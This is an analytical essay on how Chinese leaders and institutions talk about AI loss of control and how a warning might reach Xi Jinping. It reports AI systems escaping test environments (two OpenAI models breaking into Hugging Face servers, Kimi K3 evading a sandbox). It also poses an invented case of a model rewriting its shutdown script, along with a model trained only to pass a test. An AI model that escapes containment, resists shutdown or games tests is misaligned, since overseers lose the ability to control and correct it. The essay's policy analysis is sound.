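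Technical advice probably faces less censorship than advice on foreign policy. Internal reports help officials track air pollution in Hebei province, and in Hunan they have guided the disposal of spoiled pickles. MERICS, a German research institute on China, finds that the public availability of information varies greatly between fields, and that information about citizens' daily lives is still widely available. Research cited by Egorov and Sonin found that Chinese censors tended to leave criticism of the government online and remove posts that could help people organise. No comparable study of internal reports exists, but the case of the expert who would not mention Zelenskyy suggests a similar distinction, since a practical suggestion for a ministry was acceptable but a request to Xi was not.

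### Is AI risk a technical or a political subject?

AI risk is partly technical and partly political, and whether a warning is filtered out depends on what the expert asks for. An expert can write that AI models deceive their testers without offending any Chinese leader. Much of the research is foreign, and Zeng Yi has already described this behaviour in *People's Daily*. Such a finding should get through about as easily as one on pollution.

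Evidence against a Chinese company is more sensitive because AI is a favoured industry. Many reports reach Beijing through local party offices, whose officials want their cities to prosper. Hangzhou's office is among the most successful at getting reports to Beijing, and the city is home to both DeepSeek and Alibaba. Its officials would have reason to hesitate before telling Xi that a local company's model was dangerous. A national institute can avoid this conflict of interest. CAICT has published safety tests that included models from both companies, so criticism of national champions is possible when it is specific and comes with a technical fix.

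A recommendation that China hold back its most advanced AI, or rely on the United States to do the same, would have the most difficulty reaching Xi. It touches on the rivalry with Washington, a subject on which few opinions are safe to express. It also contradicts Xi's description of AI as strategic, and Beijing has rejected calls for a slowdown. An expert could still describe the danger accurately but recommend something modest, such as more testing or an emergency plan. Xi would then receive the warning without the expert's real conclusion, and might reasonably infer that testing was enough.

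Zeng's general call for caution in *People's Daily* fits this pattern, as does the Chinese version of CnAISDA's founding document, which lacks thresholds. These experts may be blunter in private, or may really believe that modest measures would work. Xi's July 2026 remark about loss of control has probably made it safer to report that danger, since an author can now quote him, but it doesn't protect an expert who wants China to slow down.

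## Have warnings of AI catastrophe reached the leadership?

Xi Jinping has spoken publicly of preventing loss of control over AI, but he is not known to have mentioned extinction. In November 2026 the party's theory journal printed a warning that AI could threaten human survival. Official language has changed a great deal since 2023, when the leaders' statements on AI security were mainly about protecting the party's rule. But the most senior statements still don't define the danger, and the most explicit warnings come from technical committees and a journal.

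### Political security and public safety, 2023–2024

On 30 May 2023 Xi chaired a meeting of the party's National Security Commission. According to Xinhua's summary, quoted in Associated Press' *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023), the meeting called for protecting political security and improving the "security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". In party usage, political security means above all the survival of Communist rule. The phrase "worst-case and extreme scenarios", also in the summary, applied to national security as a whole, not AI specifically.

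On the same day, hundreds of scientists and executives abroad signed a statement that AI posed a risk of extinction. It came out too late to influence the commission, though an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development had been circulating since March. Chinese regulators issued binding rules for generative AI that July, but they had published a draft in April, so the meeting did not prompt those rules either.

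In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles aimed at other governments. One principle was that AI should always remain under human control, and he has used almost the same words ever since.

In July 2024, the Central Committee's Third Plenum adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The phrase appears in a passage on public safety, close to food, medicines and biosecurity, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of harm to ordinary people as well as threats to the party. This is the party's most authoritative text on AI safety, but it is compatible with almost any view of the danger because the drafters did not specify what kind of harm they meant.

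Ding Xuexiang, who heads the science commission, said at Davos in January 2025 that a driver can't press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work. He was arguing that safety makes fast development possible, not that China should slow down.

### The safety frameworks and the emergency plan

The first official Chinese document to describe AI escaping control was the original AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024, which experts drafted under the internet regulator's guidance. They wrote that they could not rule out a future AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, and so competing with humans for control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, compares this with the September 2025 version, in which the drafters added that an AI's intelligence might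 make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" before it did these things. They also adopted a new principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control".

Expert commentaries on the second version went further. One on the regulator's website explained the new principle as a guard against risks to human survival and development. Sheehan and Singer report another, in which Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. So the idea that AI might threaten humanity's survival appeared in Chinese regulatory writing before it appeared in the party's theory journal.

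Most work to implement these non-binding frameworks has so far concerned dangers short of catastrophe. Four months after the first version, the committee responsible published a draft list of the technical standards needed to implement it. The first standards to take effect covered the labelling of AI-generated content. Ten days after the second version, the committee invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks by a system's intelligence, its purpose and the scale of its use.

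Sheehan and Singer think the first two versions were not aimed mainly at foreign readers, although both came with an official English translation. The first had already led to Chinese standards, and the regulator released the second during a domestic cybersecurity week, although the UN General Assembly was due to meet the following week. A third version appeared in September 2026, according to Nicolas Miailhe, a co-founder of the group AI Safety Connect. He told The Paper, in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026), that it clearly identified loss of control and malicious users as dangers.

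In February 2025 the central authorities also revised the national emergency plan, which sets out how officials should prepare for disasters. It now covers AI security incidents along with earthquakes and epidemics. Listing AI with disasters that kill large numbers of people may reflect concern about catastrophe, but an AI incident serious enough to need an emergency response could also be a payment system failure or a cyberattack on a power grid. Chinese emergency law includes prevention and early detection, so the plan gives officials a reason to look for dangerous AI before an accident. Xi asked for similar preparations at the Politburo study session two months later.

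Officials also use the phrase "loss of control" for much more ordinary problems. In May 2026 the internet regulator and other departments issued guidelines for AI agents that list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, together with data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. An agent deleting the wrong files would count as a loss of control in this sense. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

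### Xi's speeches of July 2026

Xi warned of loss of control in January 2026, when the Politburo studied future industries, but he was talking about new technologies in general. On 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a change in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

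Chinese scientists often use this metaphor, and it doesn't show which harms he meant. The attention he gave the subject is better evidence of a change. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group points out in DigiChina's collection of comments that leaders used to mention safety at the end of their speeches or in a brief list with other topics. She thinks Xi dealt with it more substantially on 8 July, and again nine days later in Shanghai.

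Xi's fullest public statement on AI is his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He opened with questions, including "How to get along with thinking machines?" In the second of his four main points, which was about risk, he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "prevent abuses and malicious use, and ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end of the speech, he said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

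The speech therefore covers both misuse and loss of control, but not extinction. Xi announced no new measures to deal with either danger. His new commitments were 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, AI cooperation centres with regional organisations, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The following month a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

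Xi has referred to "inherent and secondary risks", and Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS thinks the word "inherent" could mean that he is worried about flaws in the design of AI models, including unpredictable behaviour. But she sees no clear sign that China's leaders share AI safety researchers' concern about systems with the wrong goals.

A later *People's Daily* article, reprinted on *Qiushi*'s website on 1 December, makes Xi's use of "inherent" a weaker clue. In the reprinted text, Zhang Hongshi, head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, classed hallucinations, data misuse and deepfakes as inherent and application risks. He classed the public dangers that follow from a system going out of control as secondary. If Xi used "inherent" in the same way, he was referring to current and fairly modest problems.

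The party press had no agreed interpretation in July either. The day before the Shanghai speech, the party's theory journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") ran an essay that, on Arcesati's reading, treated human control as preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI. Two days after the speech, a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website praised Xi's image of AI as a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The commentator's examples of risk were biased algorithms, people seeing only opinions like their own, and misuse of data.

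On 24 July the same website published a very different piece, under the name Zhong Yan, about an incident earlier that month in which two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment. The models had been taking a test of their hacking ability, worked out that the platform Hugging Face might hold material about it, and broke into the company's servers. Zhong compared them to a candidate who leaves the exam room to search the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong then explained the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that turns the whole planet into paperclips, and cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI escapes control completely. Zhong also gave the AI scientist Yann LeCun's opposing view, and concluded that more and more people consider the risk real.

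Zhong's commentary is one of the clearest explanations of loss of control in the party's media, and it was written for the public. But Zhong ruled out refusing to develop AI and blamed the incident partly on America's reliance on the market and neglect of safety, so an official could accept the whole piece and conclude that the problem was American.

### Chen Yixin's essay and the calls to slow down

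In September 2026, American warnings about extinction from AI became a political issue in China. On 8 September the American news site Axios reported that three researchers at Anthropic feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade. The party-owned *Global Times* relayed the story, and Guangming Online carried it on 10 September, according to the translation in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also calling for AI companies to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the call.

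Beijing rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), an opinion column by Catherine Thorbecke in The Straits Times. The *Global Times* called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War" tactic. These responses were about American companies' motives and proposed remedy, so they are compatible with believing that the danger is real. The official frameworks had already described much the same danger.

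Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI on 13 September. He worked under Xi in Zhejiang province and runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, so he is one of the officials best placed to warn Xi privately. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Chen set out six principal risks, including a threat to the security of China's political regime. Chen also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious dangers to China's critical information infrastructure.

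Foreign reports focused on the party's hold on power. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) presents the essay as a warning of an immediate risk to party rule. Thorbecke similarly argues that Beijing worries less about rogue machines than about people using AI to tear society apart. The dangers in this coverage, instability and misuse by hostile foreigners, are much closer to the language of May 2023 than to the scenario in the safety frameworks.

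Chen's essay also suggests what his ministry tells the leaders privately, since a minister is unlikely to publish one set of priorities and argue for another behind closed doors. If so, the security services may be giving Xi frequent and alarming reports about AI that describe the threat as coming from American companies and their users. Such reports encourage a leader to catch up, whereas someone who fears that any country could lose control of its own systems would want him to draw a different conclusion.

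### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI systems, each generation faster than the last, until people can no longer follow what is happening. On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi* published an article warning that AI could develop goals in such a process that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan's judgement that this is the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

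The Central Committee publishes *Qiushi*, and officials read it to learn how the party wants them to think about a subject. An article by Xi sets out policy, while one by a scholar or the head of an institute mainly shows that the editors consider an idea acceptable. Xi did not write the article containing the warning. According to Xinhua's summary, *第22期《求是》杂志发表习近平总书记重要文章* (2026), the article under his name in the 16 November issue was a set of extracts on cooperation in the Asia-Pacific. The summary mentions AI only as a field for practical cooperation. As jacquesthibs notes, some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The article containing the warning did not call for slower development.

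The Chinese term it used, *zhineng baofa*, is also looser than the English one. Some Chinese readers take it to mean a burst of intelligence, which could describe the rapid progress of recent years. But the reference to human survival makes a harmless reading much less plausible.

The 2025 framework had already included a scenario of a sudden leap in AI intelligence followed by a struggle for control, and the commentary on the regulator's website had mentioned human survival. In November, the same scenario appeared in the party's main theory journal, where officials with no interest in technical standards could find it.

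Five months earlier, in June 2026, *Red Flag Manuscript*, which *Qiushi* also produces, ran an essay by Yang Jianlei that took nearly the opposite view. Yang argued that AI is a tool, not a mysterious form of "digital life", and has no independent consciousness. He thought that panic about machines replacing humans came from ignorance of the technology and could lead to strategic misjudgement. His position is rooted in the party's Marxism, which treats machines as instruments of production. A party theorist who accepts it needs a reason to believe that an instrument could acquire goals. Fang Binxing's argument about agents trained by reward, which does not depend on consciousness, might provide one.

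The party has not yet adopted the new language as a set phrase. If it had, officials and provincial scholars would be repeating it. Zhang Hongshi's article in *People's Daily*, published two weeks after the November warning, quoted Xi's July speech and mentioned systems going out of control. It recommended audits, testing, human backup for high-risk systems and clearer legal responsibility, but did not mention an intelligence explosion or human survival. This is only weak evidence that the November warning was a one-off, because two weeks is a short time and Zhang may have written the article before the warning.

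### Xi and Trump in Shenzhen

Xi and Trump had already discussed AI in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. The White House said they had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry was more guarded, saying that it respected Trump's choice of term and attached importance to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). On 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new term in official documents and gave regulators 60 days to define it, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

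Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the *Qiushi* article. Xi said that their countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) covers this in a single sentence between remarks on crime and Taiwan, and does not record a reply from Trump on the subject. The same day, Trump came out against global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

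Trump described the meeting in stronger terms, saying the next day that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. This would extend a promise that Xi and President Biden made in November 2024 to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has published rules to carry out the new understanding. The dispute over American restrictions on AI chips also remained open, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

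Trump also said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance. By then "super intelligence" was the Trump administration's official name for ordinary AI, and Trump said that he and Xi had not gone into a definition, so his remark doesn't show that they discussed machines that surpass people at everything. They may have talked about superintelligence without anyone mentioning the risk of losing control of it. The Chinese readout uses the term "artificial intelligence" throughout.

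### Which channel carried the warning?

The table puts the main statements in date order, with the most serious danger that each one names.

| Statement | Who made it | Most serious danger named |
|---|---|---|
| Security meeting, May 2023 | Commission chaired by Xi | Threats to political security |
| Third Plenum, July 2024 | Central Committee | Not specified |
| First safety framework, September 2024 | Experts under the internet regulator | AI competing with humans for control |
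| Emergency plan, February 2025 | Central authorities | "AI security incidents" |
| Second safety framework, September 2025 | Experts under the internet regulator | Loss of control after a sudden leap in intelligence; weapons of mass destruction |
| Speech to scientists, 8 July 2026 | Xi | A "double-edged sword" |
| World AI Conference, 17 July 2026 | Xi | Loss of control, undefined |
| Essay, September 2026 | Minister of state security | Threats to the regime and critical infrastructure |
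| *Qiushi* article, November 2026 | Central Committee's journal | Threat to human survival |
| Meeting with Trump, November 2026 | Xi | AI outside human control, undefined |

A warning has reached Xi in a limited sense. He used the words "loss of control" in a speech, so somebody had raised the subject with his staff, and he evidently approved the wording. The public texts don't show whether he has also heard the underlying argument, that a sufficiently capable system might resist correction, and they show even less about who told him.

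Xi's favourite phrase, about human control, has the best documented history. Xue Lan's committee used the same Chinese words in the ethical norms it published in 2021, and Xi used them in his initiative of October 2023 and his speech of July 2026. But officials repeated the phrase for five years, often in documents about developing AI faster, so it is a poor measure of alarm. Speechwriters may have copied it from the 2023 initiative without knowing that Xue had anything to do with it.

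Expert influence is easiest to establish for the safety frameworks. The second framework names its contributors, who came from government-linked technical bodies, research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Part of the first framework resembles the work of Chinese scientists. It lists self-awareness among the steps by which an AI might escape control, and Zhang Bo and Gao Wen had also connected loss of control with machine consciousness, which most Western safety researchers do not. The resemblance is only a hint of their influence, because self-aware machines are also a staple of science fiction. No public document connects the frameworks to Xi's speeches.

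The timing of individual warnings is weaker evidence than it looks that they reached the leadership. On 4 July 2026, four days before Xi addressed the scientists, Zeng Yi told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction had always existed, according to Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). Xi's staff had probably finished most of the speech by then. Zeng has also given similar warnings since at least 2023, so almost any speech by Xi on AI would come soon after one of them.

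Foreign events explain several of the statements at least as well. Zhong's commentary openly responded to the OpenAI incident, and Chen named two American models. The *Qiushi* article appeared seven weeks after a paper in which 22 researchers, including Hinton and senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, warned of an intelligence explosion that could end in human extinction. According to *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대* (Jeong 2026), they expected AI to automate most complex AI research projects within two years. The article's whole argument could have come from that paper or from press reports about it. Xi's July speeches are harder to explain this way. The OpenAI incident probably became public too late to affect them, although Anthropic had announced Mythos three months earlier.

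Xiaomeng Lu's explanation is China's own progress in AI. When Chinese models were well behind, she argues, officials could treat the most serious dangers as distant. Now that the models are near the frontier, China also needs to show foreign governments that it takes those dangers seriously if it wants to lead on AI. The World AI Conference and the meeting with Trump both suited that message, so diplomacy could explain much of what Xi said there. It is a weaker explanation for his 8 July speech to Chinese scientists. Since then, a Chinese model has also given cause for concern. In August 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

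These explanations can all be partly true, because foreign events often prompt leaders to seek advice from Chinese experts. A leader who hears that an American model has broken out of its test environment will want to know whether the story is accurate and whether a Chinese model could do the same. He would probably ask CAICT, the Ministry of State Security or a trusted academician, and the answer would decide how seriously he took the story. The expert would then have mattered a great deal, even though the warning began abroad. But unless someone publishes the request or the reply, outsiders couldn't tell this apart from a case in which officials had only read the news.

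## Could Xi Jinping be persuaded to act?

Xi Jinping already supports monitoring, early warning and emergency planning for AI. Persuading him to slow its development, or to sign a binding agreement that limits it, would be much harder. He would have to believe that AI could escape human control, that this could happen soon, and that preventing it is worth giving up some of AI's benefits. His public record offers fairly good evidence that he holds the first belief, weak evidence that he holds the second, and almost none that he holds the third.

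### What Xi would have to accept

The best evidence that Xi thinks AI could escape control is still his call in Shanghai to "forestall loss of control". In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) finds this a striking way to end a speech aimed largely at developing countries and foreign businesses, but cautions that Chinese officials have also used the phrase for malfunctions in AI-run industrial systems. Xi said earlier in the speech that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity", which could fit a concern that AI will malfunction rather than that it will resist human control.

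Most Chinese policymakers seem to hold the milder view that AI is powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. On 16 November, *Qiushi* published both a warning of a threat to human survival and an essay by the philosopher Zhou Guoping, who called AI a machine, not a new species, and saw no clear sign that it would become conscious.

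Xi has said less about timing. He described AI's progress as "staggering" and quoted an old saying that "a man of wisdom adapts to changes". Sheehan thinks the saying hints that policy could change if the technology does, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. Xi gave no date for any danger, and the programmes he announced run for five years, which suggests he expects AI to stay manageable for at least that long.

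Chinese companies could give Xi the impression that the danger is near or that it is far off. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to pose the risks that Americans were debating, and said its developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks". *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) discusses his remarks alongside the third version of China's safety framework, which describes a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and urges vigilance over whether it could exceed human control. Some developers are trying to speed up that trend. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". The timing matters to Xi because, if the danger is ten years away, he can let Chinese companies catch up first and restrict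 them later.

Xi has not proposed slowing AI development, either alone or together with the United States. On 14 September 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that American "fear-mongering" would only hamper good governance of AI, according to Forlini's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). But Chinese leaders do ask for international rules. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said at Davos in 2025 that "reckless competition" between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores. MIRI lists the remark in its collection of promising signals. Xi raised human control of AI again at the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

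The two leaders' agreement in November to keep humans involved in military decisions is the closest Xi has recently come to accepting a limit on AI. But it covers only military use, and would let companies build systems as capable as they like.

### The hopeful case

Optimists think Xi could be persuaded because the Communist Party would not tolerate an AI system that ignored orders, however much it contributed to the economy. The party has spent decades making sure that no army, company, church or newspaper in China escapes its authority. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, raised a similar concern about control when he told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse", and that people need "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments".

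The government has also slowed its AI industry before. For about six months in 2023, it kept Chinese companies from launching rivals to ChatGPT while officials wrote standards, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast whose host, Nathan Labenz, spent two weeks in the country in July 2026. Companies now deal with the Cyberspace Administration every week, and sometimes every day. Provincial and then national officials review a service before it joins the register of approved ones. If the government wanted to test for dangerous behaviour, it could add those tests to the existing review.

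Xi's security doctrine also helps the argument. He tells officials to practise "bottom-line thinking", working out the worst that could happen and preparing for it. Sheehan points out that the Chinese phrase translated as "line of security" in the official English version of the Shanghai speech literally means "safety bottom line". The doctrine applies even to disasters a leader thinks unlikely, so if advisers convinced Xi that AI had even a one in twenty chance of escaping control, he would have a reason to prepare under his own doctrine.

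If Xi were convinced, he could get the whole system to act. No court or opposition party could block him, and he approved the Wuhan lockdown within days of the specialists' visit. Even his vaguer remarks have practical effects, because people cite them in regulatory disputes and major grant applications. Sheehan expects the line on loss of control to help people working to test for it and prevent it. There are now many more of them. By mid-2026, Chinese researchers were publishing 50 to 60 papers a month on the safety of advanced AI, up from a couple a month in 2023, according to Concordia AI's database.

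### The sceptical case

Sceptics doubt that the party means the same thing by safety. Alex Colville of the China Media Project examined the safety standards for generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025. They require developers to test a model with at least 2,000 questions and update the list every month. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. A body involved in the drafting also helped write a set of sample questions that test whether a model identifies advocating human rights as something that can threaten state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed China's 2024 safety commitments contributed to the standards.

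The same priorities appear in newer areas of policy. China's first technical document on emergency response for generative AI dealt mainly with harmful content, Sheehan notes, so Xi's call for emergency response systems may not mean what foreign safety researchers hope. According to Thorbecke's earlier column in The Straits Times, the security minister Chen Yixin was most worried in his September essay about deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" that could damage social stability, and he did not mention human extinction.

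AI is also central to Xi's plans for growth. He told the Shanghai audience that China's core AI industries were worth at least a trillion yuan, more than double the government's 2025 target. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin 2026) describes how China came to treat science as the fastest way to develop, and how rising living standards gave most citizens strong confidence in progress. The party also teaches that foreign powers could humiliate China for a century largely because it had missed the industrial revolution. A leader who holds this view believes that falling behind has already been catastrophic for China once, but has no example of anyone losing control of AI.

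The party's press presents caution as acceptable only if progress continues. In July a commentator on *Qiushi*'s website wrote that stability is needed to avoid recklessness, and speed to avoid stagnation. The Zhong Yan commentary that took loss of control seriously also criticised the European Union for regulating AI too strictly.

Finally, many Chinese experts regard American calls for a slowdown as a way to hold China back. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reports that the *Global Times* quoted some who said that the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to stop both want to contain China. Someone who believes this can't treat any American position as evidence of good faith. American controls on advanced chips lend the suspicion some support and may also have made Chinese officials more determined. Yang Jianlei, who dismissed fears of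 AI as a new form of life, argued in the same essay that foreign pressure would push China to build its own chips and software.

### How the two sides answer each other

Labenz thinks the political reading of "loss of control" is incomplete. The party can fear both a chatbot that criticises it and an agent that nobody can stop, and the officials who test for one could test for the other. But sceptics make a good point that Chinese rules apply to the services companies offer the public, not to the underlying models. A laboratory could lose control of a model it was using internally long before it asked for permission to launch.

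The argument about the party's love of control also has a weakness, which is that people used to being in control may overestimate their ability to regain it. Labenz found officials and researchers fairly relaxed about releasing models that anyone can download, partly because they believe they could undo a mistake inside China. They think they could press cloud providers to drop the model, remove it from download sites and find hidden computers by their electricity use. Optimists can answer only that good evidence might change this belief.

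Both sides of the argument about growth are partly right. The 2023 delay did China little economic harm because officials held up products while research continued. Halting the training of the most advanced models would do far more. But factories and hospitals also need AI systems that their operators can control, so Xi could fund better testing and reliable off-switches without giving up his economic plans.

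An agreement that bound both countries would be harder to dismiss as containment, since it would restrict the American companies that are now ahead. A sceptic would say that freezing AI at its present level would preserve those companies' lead. Enforcement would also be difficult. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, argues that Chinese regulators follow the party's mandates and may lack the independence to enforce one. China would probably comply for as long as Xi wanted to.

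The optimists give good reasons to expect more testing, emergency powers and rules for AI agents, but they do not show that Xi would slow China down. On that question, the sceptics' arguments are stronger.

### A Chinese model that resists shutdown

Suppose a state-backed laboratory tests a leading Chinese company's newest model. The testers give it a long programming task and tell it that they will switch it off before it finishes. In 30 of 200 attempts, the model rewrites the shutdown script. The company replies that the test was artificial and that no customer would use the model that way. The laboratory's director decides that Xi should know. The case and its numbers are invented, and the delays in the table are rough guesses based on how each channel has worked before.

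| Channel | Likely gatekeeper | Possible delay | Likely distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | Local party office, then the General Office | One to four weeks | Resistance becomes a technical fault |
| Academician's letter | Xi's private office | Days to a few weeks | Little in the text, but a sceptical colleague may contradict it |
| Think tank | The industry ministry | Two to six months | The result becomes one score among many |
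| Study session | The General Office and the Central Policy Research Office | Six months to more than a year | The lecture balances the danger against the benefits |

An internal report would be quick to write, and the finding suits the format because officials can check it. The laboratory's managers would probably soften the report first, since they may need the company's cooperation for future tests. If the report went through the local party office, officials who want the company to prosper might describe the behaviour as an agent "exceeding its permissions". Official guidelines already treat that as an ordinary security problem, so the General Office could reasonably send the report to a ministry instead of to Xi. Sending it through Xinhua or a national agency would avoid the local office, but the author would still have only a few pages to explain why a failed laboratory test matters.

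An academician like Andrew Yao, whose letter Xi answered in 2024, could keep the explanation intact. He could describe the experiment in two pages and ask for one thing, such as an order that no company may use the model until an outside team has tested it. The main obstacle would be a secretary who sent the letter to the science commission instead. Even if Xi read it, he would probably ask for a second opinion. An academician who thinks large models only predict text, or who fears falling behind more than losing control, could then persuade him that the result was a curiosity.

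CAICT could settle some of that disagreement by repeating the test on several models. If it confirmed the result, the industry ministry would take it seriously and could make the test a requirement. But the ministry also promotes the industry, so it might withhold the result until the company had released a corrected version, or publish only an average score without naming any company. By the time the report reached the leaders, the company could say it had fixed the fault, although it might only have trained the model to behave well in that test.

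A study session would come last, because it takes months to prepare. The lecturer would also have to present the views of those who thought the test meant little. The session would be most useful after Xi had made up his mind, because officials across the country would then study his speech.

The laboratory could instead report the result to the Cyberspace Administration, which could keep the model off its register without involving Xi, though the company might go on using the model internally. It could also treat the result as an AI security incident under the national emergency plan, but an official could say that a test that harmed nobody was not an incident. The new channel between Beijing and Washington would probably not help, because China would have to tell its main rival about a weakness in one of its best models.

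The academician's letter looks most promising if another laboratory repeats the test first. Independent checking would take only two weeks and would give Xi's staff an answer to the company's objections. The letter should then ask for something Xi can order immediately. Even so, the letter would mainly support the claim that AI can resist control. Xi could accept the finding, have the model corrected, and see no reason to slow the rest of the industry.

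### What might change Xi's mind

A serious accident in China would probably do the most to persuade Xi. Chinese leaders have often acted quickly after a visible disaster. Zhong blamed the OpenAI incident on American carelessness, but a domestic accident would be hard to explain that way. If criminals used a Chinese model to shut down a city's hospitals, Xi might tighten control of users rather than models. An agent that spread through company networks on its own would show the danger of losing control much more clearly. Local officials or the company involved might also hide the cause. In the worst case, the first unmistakable accident would come too late for anyone to learn from it.

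Evidence from Chinese models could have some of the same effect without the damage, and it would answer Eric Xu's suggestion that Chinese companies are too far behind to face these risks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has already got round the restrictions of a test environment. A DeepSeek paper calls the behaviour of AI agents "untrustworthy", and it lists the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as a co-author. Xi may take such an admission from a Chinese entrepreneur more seriously than a warning from an American one, who could have a commercial or political motive.

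A trusted sponsor could make sure Xi saw this evidence. Ding is the obvious candidate, since he heads the science commission and has warned of reckless competition. Another is Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary and a former president of Tsinghua University. He opened the conference where Xi spoke in July, and Sheehan thinks he is interested enough in AI to take a larger part in national policy. Neither man is known to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, so an expert would first have to convince one of them.

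Zhou Bowen, who directs the state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, may have the most useful argument for such a sponsor. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* includes him among the Chinese scientists who speak most openly about safety. In 2024 he proposed that AI's capability and safety should rise together, along a 45-degree line on a graph. Officials can welcome this idea because it doesn't require China to stop developing AI. But if safety falls behind, China can return to the line only by improving safety faster or letting capability grow more slowly. Labenz judges that China is clearly below the line now, and he found little disagreement about that among the people he met. Zhou's principle could therefore justify a slowdown in Chinese terms, without citing an American proposal.

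American restraint would remove the best argument against such a slowdown, since each government can currently cite the other as its reason for not slowing down. Washington has so far shown little restraint. On the day that Guo complained of fear-mongering, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the American government was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies in November, as the two leaders agreed on military AI. A credible offer would have to include limits on American companies that China could verify. Xi might still suspect a trick, but he would have something to bargain over.

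Smaller steps do not depend on Washington. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China predicts more testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. Such measures would let Xi respond to a warning without accepting that China must hold back, so they are the most likely result if an expert persuades him that the danger is real.

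### Who can correct Xi if he is wrong?

Xi's power makes him worth persuading, but it also makes his mistakes dangerous. In a personalist system, where authority depends on one man more than on institutions, few people can tell the leader that he has misunderstood something. Bequelin finds little in Chinese society to balance the state, since the party strictly controls the media, universities and independent organisations. In another country, such institutions might expose a mistake that officials were afraid to mention.

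Officials can also repeat Xi's own opinions to him as if they were new information. Halter (2026) observes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that Chen Yixin's essay on AI repeats phrases from Xi's Shanghai speech. Ministers may write their private reports in the same way. If Xi wrongly believed that engineers could always switch off a dangerous system, reports that repeated this belief would make him more confident in it.

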